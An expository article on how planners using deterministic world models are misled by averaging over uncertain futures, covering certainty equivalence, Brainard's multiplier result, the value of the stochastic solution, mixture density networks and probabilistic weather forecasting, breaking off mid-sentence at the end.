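# Deterministic and probabilistic world models: how planners are misled when uncertainty about the future is left out

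## What are world models, planners and point predictions?

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts how an agent's action will change its environment. A robot arm can use one to estimate, before it moves, where a cup will end up if the gripper drags it ten centimetres to the left. A second program, the planner, compares the predicted results of many possible actions and picks the ones that score best. Many world models return a point prediction, which is a single future for each course of action, with no estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. The planner treats that prediction as certain, which is harmless on some tasks but produces plans that fail on others.

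The idea of a world model is older than deep learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a control system an extra module for predicting future inputs from past inputs and actions. The term is now used more widely and loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in computer vision often use it for generators of video or 3D scenes, while in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) it means a model of how one state leads to the next. Planning needs the second kind. The same paper distinguishes the world model, which predicts the next state, from the agent, which selects the action.

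### States, actions and rollouts

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions. The state, s, is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For the arm, it includes the joint angles and the cup's position and weight. The action, a, is what the agent does at one step. The reward, r, is a number that scores the step. A transition is one step of interaction, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the new state. A trajectory is a series of transitions. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards.

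A world model usually predicts one transition at a time. To look further ahead, the planner feeds the model's own output back in as the next input:

ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀), ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁), ŝ₃ = f(ŝ₂, a₂), and so on.

The hats mark predictions. Only s₀ is observed, and each later state is predicted from the one before it. This predicted sequence is called a rollout, and the number of steps it covers is its horizon. Some systems use rollouts in advance to train a policy, a rule that maps states directly to actions. Murphy calls this background planning. Other systems use rollouts to search for actions at the moment of decision.

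### One planning cycle on a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a search of this second sort, in which a robot arm has to move its gripper to the position shown in a photograph, the goal image, using a single ordinary camera. An encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a grid of numbers called features, processes both the goal image and the current camera image. The world model predicts how the features will change as the arm moves. The planner tries to minimize the distance between the predicted features and those of the goal image, rather than maximize a reward.

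The search procedure is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. One cycle goes like this:

1. The robot takes a camera image and the encoder turns it into features.
2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, all of the same length, from normal distributions with mean zero and variance one.
3. The world model rolls out every sequence, and the planner scores each by how close its last predicted features come to the goal.
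4. The planner keeps the few best sequences, computes their mean and variance at each step, and draws the next batch from normal distributions with those values. It repeats this for several rounds, so that the samples gather around whatever has scored well.
5. The mean of the final distribution becomes the plan. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new image and returns to step 1.

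Going back to step 1 after each action is called replanning, and control engineers call the whole loop model predictive control (MPC) or receding-horizon control. In three reaching tasks, the arm in *V-JEPA 2* came within 4 cm of its target, and the distance shrank at every step. Replanning helps because a new image replaces a prediction with an observation, so an error in one cycle need not carry over into the next. Its benefit is limited because the robot still chooses each action based on a rollout, and the new image arrives only after that action is done.

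Planning this way takes many predictions. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reports the settings for a family of Meta models with up to 8 billion parameters, running on a real arm. The planner looks five steps ahead, samples 4,096 action sequences per round and refits its distribution to the best 20. The first plan takes 15 rounds, or about 307,000 single-step predictions before the arm moves. The robot then carries out two actions between plans, and each later plan starts from what is left of the previous one and needs only 10 rounds. Other systems use the same loop with different details. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) uses three rounds and replans at every control step, and *DexLatentWorld* (2026) draws its first batch from a distribution fitted to the actions it infers from training data.

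### One future or a distribution over futures

A deterministic world model is a function,

s' = f(s, a),

where s' is the next state. The same state and action always give the same prediction. The models of Zholus and colleagues are of this type: one pass through the network yields one set of features for the next frame. A probabilistic world model gives a distribution instead,

p(s' | s, a),

which assigns a probability to every possible next state. To make a rollout from it, the planner draws a next state at random at each step, so two rollouts of the same actions can end differently, and the planner can average the reward over many of them.

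Deterministic and probabilistic models are closely related. Murphy writes a random transition as a deterministic function with an additional noise input, and in that notation a point predictor is a model with the noise left out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) instead treats a deterministic network as a probabilistic one that puts all its probability on a single point. In both cases, "deterministic" describes the model, and the world it represents may still be random.

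What does a point predictor predict, then, when several things could happen? That depends on the error it minimises in training. The usual choice, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is the mean squared error on the next state. Write m for the true average of s' given s and a, and c for the model's prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(s' − c)² | s, a] = Var(s' | s, a) + (m − c)².

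The first part does not depend on c, and the second is zero when c = m. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, training drives the prediction to the conditional mean.

Suppose a robot arm tries to drag a cup 10 cm. The grip holds seven times in ten, and the cup moves the full distance. The other three times, the fingers slip and the cup stays put. The conditional mean is 7 cm, so a network that minimises squared error learns to predict 7 cm, even though the cup never moves that distance. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates the same effect with a distribution whose mean lies away from its several peaks.

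Minimising absolute error instead gives the median outcome, which for the cup is 10 cm, as if slipping never happened. Both *V-JEPA 2* and Zholus and colleagues train on absolute error in feature space, so their models approximate something closer to a median than a mean for each feature. They still predict a single value for each feature, even when two outcomes are possible.

There is a tempting reply, which is that squared error already has a distribution behind it. If the model outputs a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the negative log-likelihood of an observed next state is

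(s' − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log(2πσ²).

When σ is fixed, the second term is constant and the first is squared error multiplied by a constant, so minimising squared error is the same as fitting a Gaussian of fixed width. That width is not estimated from the data. With σ = 1 cm, the model assigns the same 1 cm of spread to the slippery cup and to a block bolted to the table. Chua and colleagues reject the fixed-width Gaussian interpretation because a deterministic model with unlimited data would keep adding variance to its predictions without justification.

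The remedy is to let the network output σ² as well as μ, both depending on s and a. The log term then stops the network from lowering its loss by making σ enormous. The best value of σ² for a given situation is the average squared deviation from the mean. For the cup, this is 21 cm², which gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 cm. This estimates the spread, but the Gaussian still describes the cup poorly because it peaks at 7 cm. Chua and colleagues recommend a Gaussian only where the possible outcomes form a single cluster.

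### Three reasons for not knowing what comes next

In the example so far, the cup slips by pure chance. The same record of successes and failures could have other causes, which would need different remedies.

Uncertainty from chance in the world is called aleatoric. If the grip fails at random three times in ten, a million more trials will give a very precise estimate of the 30% failure rate but won't show whether the next attempt will hold. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, created a clean example by altering the video game Breakout, in which a ball destroys the blocks it hits. In their version, the ball has a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it, whatever the player does.

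Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Suppose the robot has dragged the cup only twice, and the grip held both times. This would happen about half the time even if the true failure rate were 30%, so two trials are too few to estimate the rate reliably. More trials would resolve the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can exist even when the world has no randomness. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a noiseless curve. A model fitted to three points on the curve is badly wrong over part of its range, but with ten points it follows the curve nearly everywhere.

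Hidden state can also make outcomes uncertain, even when nothing is random. Suppose the grip always succeeds on an empty cup and always fails on a full one, three cups in ten are full, and the camera images don't show which. Anyone who knew the full state could predict every attempt. But the images and outcomes are the same as before, with seven successes to three failures, so a network trained on them will learn the same mean of 7 cm and the same variance of 21 cm².

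This condition is called partial observability. Murphy gives the example of a robot in a building that sees a door. The same image could come from many places, and each may call for a different action. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of solitaire, where the player knows all the rules and the order of the deck is already settled, yet the next card looks random. A world can also look random when nothing is hidden. *Learning to track environment state via predictive autoencoding* (2021) mentions deterministic environments with so many parts, or such complicated rules, that an agent without a good enough model or enough computing power has to treat them as random.

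Barsainyan and colleagues give a formula that separates hidden state from chance. Let o be what the agent observes and s the true state behind it. Then

Var(s' | o, a) = E[Var(s' | s, a)] + Var(E[s' | s, a]),

where the outer expectation and the outer variance run over all the states that could lie behind o. The first term is what remains uncertain even when the state is known. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing which state it is. When the grip fails at random, the first term is 21 and the second is 0. When failure depends on whether the cup is full, the first is 0 and the second is 21. The sum is the same, which is why a model that looks only at the current image cannot tell the two cases apart.

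A robot that remembers its earlier attempts can infer whether the cup is full. If full cups always slip, one failed attempt shows that this cup is full and that the robot should try something other than pulling, whereas if the failure was bad luck, it should pull again. More examples of single images would not help, because none of them shows the cup's weight. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* lists the usual ways of supplying the missing history: feeding the model several recent observations at once, keeping an explicit estimate of the hidden state, using a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step), or adding an external memory. These methods help only to the extent that past observations contain the missing information.

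### What each kind of model can express

Chua and colleagues classify dynamics models by the kinds of uncertainty they capture. They use "ensemble" to mean a group of networks, each trained on a different random resample of the same data, and they measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks disagree.

| Model | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Single deterministic network | No | No |
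| Single probabilistic network | Yes | No |
| Ensemble of deterministic networks | No | Yes |
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | Yes | Yes |

The two middle rows are easy to confuse because both models produce some kind of spread. The two successful drags contain no variation, so a single probabilistic network fitted to them could predict almost none, though two trials are too few to justify that confidence. Chua and colleagues also warn that its variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike anything in training. An ensemble of deterministic networks instead misses the randomness in the outcome. Given enough data, all its members converge on the same 7 cm and their disagreement disappears, even though the cup still slips three times in ten. The model in the last row combines the two and is used in PETS, the planning algorithm that Chua and colleagues propose.

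A probabilistic model that receives only the current observation treats uncertainty about hidden state, such as the weight of a cup, as aleatoric, mixing it with real chance. Such a model also samples anew at every step of a rollout, so it can predict that a cup too heavy to move on the first pull will slide freely on the second. To keep the cup equally heavy throughout a rollout, a model needs a memory that it carries from step to step. The recurrent state-space model, for example, combines such a memory with a randomly sampled internal state.

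## When is planning on the expected future good enough?

A network trained on squared error predicts the average of what could happen next, and for one well-studied class of problems a planner needs nothing more. In that class, the best action under uncertainty is also the best action in a world where every unknown takes its expected value. Economists and control engineers call this property certainty equivalence. It depends on three conditions:

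- The dynamics are linear: the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action.
- The cost is quadratic: it grows with the square of the error and the square of the effort.
- The noise is additive: chance adds a random amount to the next state, and neither the state nor the action affects how large that amount tends to be.

### One push with added noise

Control engineers usually write x for the state and u for the action. Suppose a cup stands x centimetres from its mark, a robot pushes it by u, and the new distance is

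x' = ax + bu + w.

Here a is the share of the old distance that would remain without a push, b is how far the cup moves per centimetre of push, and w is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The cost is the squared distance from the mark plus a charge ru² for effort. Its expected value is

E[(ax + bu + w)² + ru²]
= (ax + bu)² + 2(ax + bu)E[w] + E[w²] + ru²
= (ax + bu)² + ru² + σ².

The middle term disappears because w averages zero. The noise leaves behind only σ², which doesn't contain u, so the same push minimises the cost with or without noise:

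u = −abx / (b² + r).

With a = b = 1, no penalty on effort and x = 10, the best push is −10. Without noise, the cost is 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 cm, the expected cost is 9, and no other push would lower it.

The noise can have a nonzero mean, as long as the planner accounts for it. Suppose w is 10 cm with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 3 cm and its median is 0. A planner that uses the mean pushes by −13 cm, for an expected cost of 21, while one that uses the median pushes by −10 cm, for an expected cost of 30. A model for certainty-equivalent planning is therefore better trained on squared error, which yields the mean, than on absolute error, which yields the median.

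### Many steps, and a paint factory

The argument extends to longer plans. At the last step, the lowest achievable cost is some multiple of x² plus a constant. The step before it is therefore another quadratic problem, with a different weight on the squared distance, and the noise again adds only a constant. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

Herbert Simon proved the many-step result in his 1956 *Econometrica* paper, *Dynamic Programming Under Uncertainty with a Quadratic Criterion Function*. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit Simon with that term and mention a similar result by Henri Theil from 1954.

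The theorem came out of a practical problem, which Klein describes in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*. Simon was on a team, funded by the US Navy, that was looking for better ways to plan production at a paint factory. The factory regularly made about 1,500 items, most of them with strongly seasonal sales, and there was too little data to estimate a full probability distribution for future demand. The team approximated the factory's costs with a quadratic function, partly because it was easy to compute and partly because it fit reasonably well, since too much stock costs money to store and too little leads to back orders and extra machine setups. With quadratic costs, the team could use an average forecast instead of the full distribution. Setting up the decision rule took three hours with a desk calculator, and each monthly decision took five minutes.

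The team estimated that its rule would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5% a year, compared with the managers' own decisions over six years. This is evidence that the whole method works better than informal judgment, but it does not show how the rule would have compared with a planner that used the full distribution of demand.

Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, made clear that the result applies to the first action. A planner can replace every future unknown with its mean, work out a full sequence of actions, and use the first one. The later actions are provisional, because the best second action depends on what happens after the first. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil advised a government planning year by year to solve the problem again when the second year arrives. Model predictive control replans in the same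 way. Under the three conditions, a robot that plans on the mean and replans after every observation does as well as any planner could with the same information.

QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture with working code, checks this numerically. Its example has the dynamics

y' = 0.9y + u + noise,

with a cost of y² + u² at each step and a discount of 5% per step over an endless future. The code solves the problem for 80 noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 3. The best rule is the same every time, and works out at about u = −0.525y. The expected total cost does change. Starting from y = 10, it is about 147 without noise and about 399 at the highest noise level. A planner that ignored the noise would choose every action correctly and still badly underestimate the cost.

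### When the action itself has an uncertain effect

Now let chance multiply the push instead of adding to the result:

x' = x + bu,

where x = 10 and b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The simplest case is a cup that sticks half the time (b = 0) and slides twice as far as intended the other half (b = 2). The dynamics are still linear in x and u for any given b, and the cost is still the squared distance. Only the third condition has gone.

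A planner that uses the mean sets b to 1 and chooses u = −10, predicting a cost of zero. But the cup either stays at 10 or slides to −10, and the cost is 100 either way, the same as if the robot had done nothing. The best push is −5, which leaves the cup at 10 or moves it to 0, for an expected cost of 50.

For a general b with mean b̄ and variance σ_b², the expected cost is

E[(x + bu)²] = (x + b̄u)² + σ_b²u².

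Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −b̄x / (b̄² + σ_b²),

and the lowest expected cost is x²σ_b² / (b̄² + σ_b²). The variance of b plays the same part here as the effort charge r did earlier. A larger push brings the average result closer to the mark but also spreads the results further apart, and at some point the extra spread outweighs the gain.

Economists call this Brainard's result. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) showed that uncertainty about how the economy responds to a policy changes which policy is best. In that setting, x is the economy's distance from its target, u is a change in policy and b is the policy's multiplier, the size of its effect. Central banks still study the problem. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* considers whether doubt about the effect of interest rates justifies a slower, smoother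 response to shocks, and *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty* (2016) uses the same kind of equation for capital requirements on banks.

Planning on the mean of b gives an expected cost 1 + σ_b²/b̄² times that of the best action. If the standard deviation of b is a tenth of its mean, the expected cost is 1% higher. If the two are equal, as with the sticking cup, it doubles. If the standard deviation is larger than the mean, planning on the mean is worse than doing nothing.

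Replanning after each push does not help a planner that sets b to 1 if b varies randomly from push to push. Suppose that on each push the cup is equally likely to stick (b = 0) or slide twice the intended distance (b = 2). The planner always pushes by the full remaining distance, so the cup either stays where it is or moves to the opposite side of the mark, and it is still 10 cm away after any number of pushes. Pushing by half the remaining distance halves the expected squared distance each time, from 100 cm² to about 3 cm² after five pushes. If b were unknown but fixed, the planner could learn it from the first push, and replanning would help a great deal.

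Uncertainty can also call for larger actions. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from Australia's central bank, extends Brainard's analysis to several periods and explores why doubt about other parameters may justify more aggressive policy. For example, suppose the robot moves the cup from x = 10 to x + u, with a penalty of u² for effort. The remaining distance to x = 0 then either vanishes or doubles, with equal probability, and the robot incurs a further penalty equal to the square of the result. On average the distance stays the same, so a planner using the mean minimises (10 + u)² + u² and pushes by −5. But the true expected penalty is 2(10 + u)² + u², because half the time the distance doubles and its penalty quadruples. The best push is −6.7, which lowers the expected penalty from 75 to 67, because the uncertainty increases the penalty for leaving an error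 uncorrected.

### The average cost and the cost of the average

All these cases follow from one fact about curved functions. A function is convex, according to Linderoth (2003), in *Stochastic Programming Modeling*, if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Squared distance is an example. Take two possible futures, y₁ with probability p and y₂ with probability 1 − p. For a convex cost f,

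f(py₁ + (1 − p)y₂) ≤ p f(y₁) + (1 − p) f(y₂).

If the cost f is convex, Jensen's inequality gives f(E[X]) ≤ E[f(X)] for any distribution of futures X. The left side is the cost of the average future, and the right side is the average cost. A planner that scores only the average future therefore never overestimates the expected cost and usually underestimates it. For a concave reward, the inequality reverses, so the planner usually overestimates the expected reward.

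For a smooth cost f, the gap between the two sides is roughly half the second derivative of f at the mean, times the variance of the outcome. For squared distance, the gap is exactly the variance.

Whether a gap leads to a bad decision depends on how much it differs between actions. In the additive case, the gap is σ² for every push, so the ranking of pushes stays the same. With an uncertain multiplier, it is σ_b²u², which penalises large pushes, so a planner that leaves it out will push too hard.

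An uneven penalty curve is enough to make the best action differ from the one chosen by planning on the expected future. Suppose additive noise shifts the result by +3 or −3 cm with equal probability, and the penalty is the square of the miss in centimeters, multiplied by four for overshooting. A planner that uses only the average outcome aims at the mark, for an expected penalty of 22.5. Aiming 1.8 cm short lowers the expected penalty to 14.4.

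Planning on the mean can do much worse when the cost jumps at a threshold. Suppose the mark is 29 cm along a table that ends at 30 cm, with the same noise and a cost of 1,000 if the cup falls. A planner that uses the mean aims at 29 cm and predicts no cost. But half the time the cup reaches 32 cm and falls, so the expected cost is 504.5. Aiming at 26 cm reduces the expected cost to 18.

Rare, extreme outcomes can mislead a planner in a different way. In an example from the notes *Certainty equivalence*, the planner must choose −1 or +1, and its cost is the distance between its choice and a random number. The number is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%. Its mean is 0, so planning on the mean makes the two choices look equally good. But −1 has an expected cost of 1, and +1 has an expected cost of 2.96. The notes use examples like this to show that a general upper bound on the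 loss, based on work by Hans Witsenhausen in 1969, cannot be improved without further assumptions. When the cost is a distance, the expected cost of planning on the mean is at most three times that of the best action.

Irreversible steps matter because replanning can't undo them. Suppose a robot is about to glue two parts together, with a 60% chance of a good fit, worth 10, and a 40% chance of a bad one, worth −10. Gluing now is worth 2 on average. Measuring first lowers the payoff by 1 but lets the robot stop if the parts don't fit, so it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 on average. A planner that models only the average future glues immediately, because in its model measuring reveals nothing new and only lowers the payoff.

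### The value of the stochastic solution

In operations research, the study of mathematical planning for organisations, the loss from planning on the mean is called the value of the stochastic solution (VSS). It is the difference in average result, over the real distribution of outcomes, between the plan with the best average result and the plan that would be best if every unknown took its mean. The VSS can't be negative, because the mean plan is one of the candidates for the best plan, and it is zero under certainty equivalence.

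The standard example, from a textbook by John Birge and François Louveaux, is a hypothetical farmer who has 500 acres and needs 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn to feed cattle. The farmer can sell any surplus and must buy whatever is missing. A quota limits how many sugar beets the farmer can sell at full price.

| Crop | Average yield per acre | Planting cost per acre | Selling price per ton | Purchase price per ton |
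|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2.5 tons | $150 | $170 | $238 |
| Corn | 3 tons | $230 | $150 | $210 |
| Sugar beets | 20 tons | $260 | $36 up to 6,000 tons, then $10 | – |

With average yields, a farmer's best plan is to plant 120 acres of wheat, 80 of corn and 300 of beets, for a profit of $118,600. But the weather can raise or lower all yields by 20%, and good, average and bad years are equally likely. The farmer has to plant before knowing which kind of year it will be. Linderoth finds that the plan with the highest expected profit is 170 acres of wheat, 80 of corn and 250 of beets.

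| Year | Profit from the mean plan | Profit from the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $148,000 | $167,000 |
| Average | $118,600 | $109,350 |
| Bad | $55,120 | $48,820 |
| Mean of the three | $107,240 | $108,390 |

The VSS is $108,390 − $107,240 = $1,150, or about 1% of profit. The forecast error is about ten times as large, since the mean plan earns an average of $11,360 less than the $118,600 forecast. As in the noisy control problem, a planner can choose a nearly optimal action even when its forecast of the outcome is far off.

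Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the beets. In an average year, 300 acres produce exactly 6,000 tons, the full quota. In a good year the extra beets sell for only $10 a ton, while in a bad year each ton short of the quota costs the farmer $36. Optimising against a single forecast put the plan at the point where the price drops. With 250 acres, the farm reaches the quota only in a good year and never sells beets at the low price.

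The better plan earns $19,000 more than the mean plan in good years, which more than makes up for earning less in average and bad years. A farmer who feared a bad harvest above all would still prefer the mean plan.

A second measure, the expected value of perfect information, is what the farmer would gain from knowing the weather before planting. With a perfect forecast every year, the average profit would be $115,406, which is $7,016 more than the best plan earns without one. Either measure can be zero while the other is positive. For the cup with additive noise and no penalty for effort, the VSS is zero, but knowing the noise in advance would save the cost of σ². For the cup that either sticks or slides twice as far, the VSS is 50, but the value of perfect information is zero because a push of −5 is right if the cup slides, and pushing doesn't help if it sticks.

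Birge and Louveaux also give an example with a larger loss. A family has $55,000 and wants $80,000 for college in 15 years, and every dollar it falls short hurts four times as much as a dollar of surplus helps. It can divide the money again between stocks and bonds every five years. In each five-year period, there is an equal chance that stocks gain 25% and bonds 14%, or that stocks gain 6% and bonds 12%. Stocks do better on average, so a planner using mean returns puts everything into stocks at the start and each time it replans. It reaches the goal half the time. The best plan starts with $13,500 in bonds, changes the split depending on returns, and misses the goal only if returns are poor in all three periods, a one-in-eight chance.

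### From linear systems to learned models

Learned world models rarely meet the conditions for certainty equivalence. Neural networks are nonlinear, and the robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* minimises a distance between image features, which need not be a quadratic function of the arm's position. Even in a linear system, a limit on the motor's force can make certainty equivalence fail when planning over several steps.

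The theorem's result can still hold approximately. Over a small enough range, a smooth function is close to linear, and a smooth cost is close to quadratic around its minimum. If the noise is small and frequent replanning corrects each error before it grows, planning on the expected future loses little performance. This is one reason to expect deterministic models to do well on some control benchmarks.

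The slippery cup of the previous section, which follows the arm only seven times in ten, falls outside that range. A model trained on squared error predicts 0.7 cm of movement for every centimetre of drag. If the target is 10 cm away, the planner chooses a drag of 14.3 cm and predicts that the cup will land exactly on target. The cup then either goes 4.3 cm too far or doesn't move at all, and the expected squared error is 43. Brainard's formula gives a drag of 10 cm and an expected squared error of 30. A planner using a model trained on absolute error would also choose 10 cm, but only because that model predicts that the cup always follows the arm.

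## What goes wrong when several possible futures are reduced to one?

With the slippery cup, planning on the average future leads to an error of only a few centimetres. The consequences can be much worse when the possible futures lie far apart and the average falls between them, because the planner then prepares for something that cannot happen. Some planners avoid averaging by picking one outcome that could actually happen and treating it as certain, but whether their plans work can then depend on luck.

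### Two lanes and an empty middle

Suppose a self-driving car is in the left lane of a two-lane road. By the time it reaches another car ahead, that car is equally likely to be in either lane. The lane centres are at −2 m and +2 m, measured from the dividing line. The planner assigns a penalty of 100 to a collision and 5 to braking in time to avoid one.

A model trained on squared error predicts the mean position, 0, which puts the other car straddling the dividing line. If both cars are 1.8 m wide, they would pass 20 cm apart with the other car in the predicted position, so the planner assigns a cost of 0 to staying in the left lane and keeps driving. The true expected cost is 0.5 × 100 = 50, ten times the cost of braking.

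The planner can make the same mistake when the odds are uneven. If the other car will be in the left lane with probability p, driving on has an expected cost of 100p, so braking is better whenever p is above 5%. But the planner brakes only when the predicted position, 2 − 4p, is within 1.8 m of its own lane centre, which requires p to be above 55%. For any p between 5% and 55%, it drives on when it should brake.

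Training on absolute error doesn't solve the problem. The model then predicts the median, which is the more likely lane, and leaves out the other one. As a result, the planner drives on whenever p is below 50%.

A single Gaussian with a learned variance does better here. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 2 m, which implies a 43% chance of a collision in the left lane, more than enough to make the planner brake. But it also implies a 63% chance of a collision astride the dividing line, where there will be no car. The Gaussian can represent the spread only by also assigning probability to the gap, so the empty middle gets the highest predicted collision risk on the road.

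### Predicting a mixture

A mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994, keeps the two futures apart. For an outcome y, it predicts a weighted sum of K Gaussians:

p(y | s, a) = Σₖ πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²).

The network computes all the numbers on the right from the state and the action. Each mean μₖ is the location of one possible future, each variance σₖ² is the uncertainty around it, and each weight πₖ is its probability, so the weights add up to 1. For the other car, a good prediction has two components with weights of 0.5 each, means of −2 and +2 m, and standard deviations of perhaps 0.2 m.

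Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability density that the mixture assigns to what actually happened. The effect on the means explains why they can stay apart. For each observed outcome, component k has a share of the credit,

rₖ = πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(y; μⱼ, σⱼ²),

and the outcome pulls that component's mean towards itself in proportion to rₖ. When the other car turns up in the right lane, nearly all the credit goes to the right-hand component, and the left-hand one hardly moves. Under squared error, by contrast, every observation pulls on the same single prediction, which settles in the middle.

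The mixture's total variance is the sum of 0.04 m² from uncertainty within each future and 4 m² from uncertainty about which future will occur, the same two sources as for the cup with a hidden weight. A single Gaussian includes only the total. A planner with the mixture can calculate the cost under each component and weight it by its probability. For the left lane this gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the planner brakes.

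Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, tested when a mixture's extra components help. A mixture network and a single-Gaussian network of almost the same size were trained to match a known distribution in a simulated two-branch problem. The noise around each branch had a standard deviation of 0.12. When the branch centres were 0.2 apart or less, the Gaussian did as well as the mixture or slightly better. This is expected, because two equal normal curves merge into one peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, which here is 0.24. With the centres 2.5 apart, the Gaussian's mismatch with the true distribution was about 87 times the mixture's.

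### A robot that may pass on either side

The second experiment in *MDN-VJEPA* measures how averaging affects plans. Its model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts encoded features of the future instead of its pixels. V-JEPA 2, which controls the robot arm described earlier, is also a JEPA. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes existing JEPA world models as largely deterministic and trained by regression.

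A simulated robot travels from left to right past a round obstacle of radius 0.18. It chooses a number, u, that shifts its whole path up or down. At the halfway point, the path randomly bends up or down by a further 0.24, and the direction is not available to the model in advance. A larger u makes the downward bend more likely. Each of the 12 steps also adds a little random noise. The total penalty is the length of the path plus 8 for a collision.

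Huang trained one mixture model and used it in two planners. One scored the mean path for each of 41 candidate actions, and the other averaged the cost over 128 paths sampled from the mixture. Huang also tested planners with other models, as well as an "oracle" that chose actions by sampling from the simulator. The results are averages over five training runs, with 160 starting positions in each.

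| What the planner uses | Collisions | Path length | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the mixture | 55.6% | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Deterministic model | 55.9% | 1.20 | 5.67 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.0% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Two weighted paths with no spread around them | 6.0% | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| Whole mixture | 0.25% | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| The simulator itself (oracle) | 0.18% | 1.16 | 1.18 |

The simulator's formulas explain the crashes. Suppose the robot starts level with the obstacle's centre. With u = 0, both real paths clear the obstacle, one 0.24 above its centre and one 0.24 below, but their mean runs through it. The planner that uses the mean therefore rejects the best action and raises u to about 0.22, where the mean path just clears the top. The upper real path is then 0.46 above the centre, which is safe, but the lower one, which has a probability of about 58%, is 0.02 below the centre and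 hits the obstacle.

Raising the collision penalty from 2 to 16 left the mean planner's collision rate near 56%, because its model predicted no collision on the path it had chosen. The Gaussian planner was too cautious, because its model placed probability in the gap between the two paths, where the obstacle is. It steered far enough to one side that both real paths passed the obstacle on that side. It never crashed, but it travelled 25% further than the planner with the whole mixture. The planner whose model contained only the two exact paths still hit the obstacle 6% of the time, because that model left out the small random deviations around each path.

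This is clean evidence for the value of the distribution, since the first and fifth rows of the table use the same trained model. It is weaker evidence of how often real robots meet such a problem. The simulator has exactly two routes, and Huang gave the mixture exactly two components. The model receives the robot's two coordinates directly instead of camera images. The robot also makes only one decision per trip, and a robot that could replan after seeing which way its path was bending might avoid many of the crashes. In general, a mixture with too few components can merge separate futures, while extra components make training harder and may still miss rare futures.

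A mixture that samples its component separately at each step can produce an inconsistent future, as with the model whose cup was too heavy on one pull and slid freely on the next. In another *MDN-VJEPA* experiment, an object turns upward, turns downward or continues straight. A model with a separate mixture for each future frame predicted all three possible positions correctly in every frame, but 99.6% of its sampled paths jumped between futures at least once. The jumps disappeared when one random choice determined the whole path.

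### Blurred storms

Weather forecasting shows the effect of averaging. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 m/s will strike one of ten regions, all equally likely, and the other nine will be calm. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a light wind of 4 m/s everywhere. Its squared errors add up to 1,440 whichever region the storm strikes. A forecast of 40 m/s in one region picked at random looks more like real weather, but its expected total is 2,880, because a misplaced storm counts as two errors, one in the predicted region and one in the region it strikes.

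A town that evacuates when forecast winds reach hurricane force, about 33 m/s, would never evacuate on the blurred forecast. If the forecast instead showed a 10% chance of 40 m/s winds, the town could weigh the drawbacks of leaving against the risk of staying.

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that Remi Lam and colleagues described in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), is a deterministic forecaster of this kind. It predicts the weather six hours ahead and feeds its output back in to reach ten days. It beat the European weather centre's leading single forecast on about 90% of the measures tested. But it was trained to minimize squared error, and Lam and colleagues noted that this encourages blurred forecasts where there is uncertainty. The blur increases further into the forecast, because small differences in today's weather lead to storms in widely different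 places a week later.

GenCast, from Ilan Price and colleagues in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), generates samples instead. It is a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later. Repeating this gives a 15-day forecast, and starting from different noise gives a different one. Each sample contains sharp storms, and differences in the storms' locations between samples show the uncertainty. GenCast was more accurate than the European centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather, on 97% of 1,320 measures, and it also forecast cyclone tracks better. Google DeepMind's cyclone model, released in June 2025, also generates samples, producing 50 scenarios for up to 15 days ahead.

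A forecaster who needs the average can still calculate it from the samples, but nobody can recover the separate storms from the average alone.

### When chance looks like choice

Keeping a single real outcome avoids impossible averages. The trouble is that somebody, or some rule, has to decide which outcome to keep.

Suppose a planner must choose between two actions. The first yields a reward of 100 with probability 0.1 and −20 otherwise, so its expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8. The second always yields 5. If the model keeps only the best outcome of each action, the planner compares 100 with 5 and chooses the first action every time. On average, it receives 13 less per choice than it would with the second action.

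The correct value of a state, leaving out rewards along the way, is

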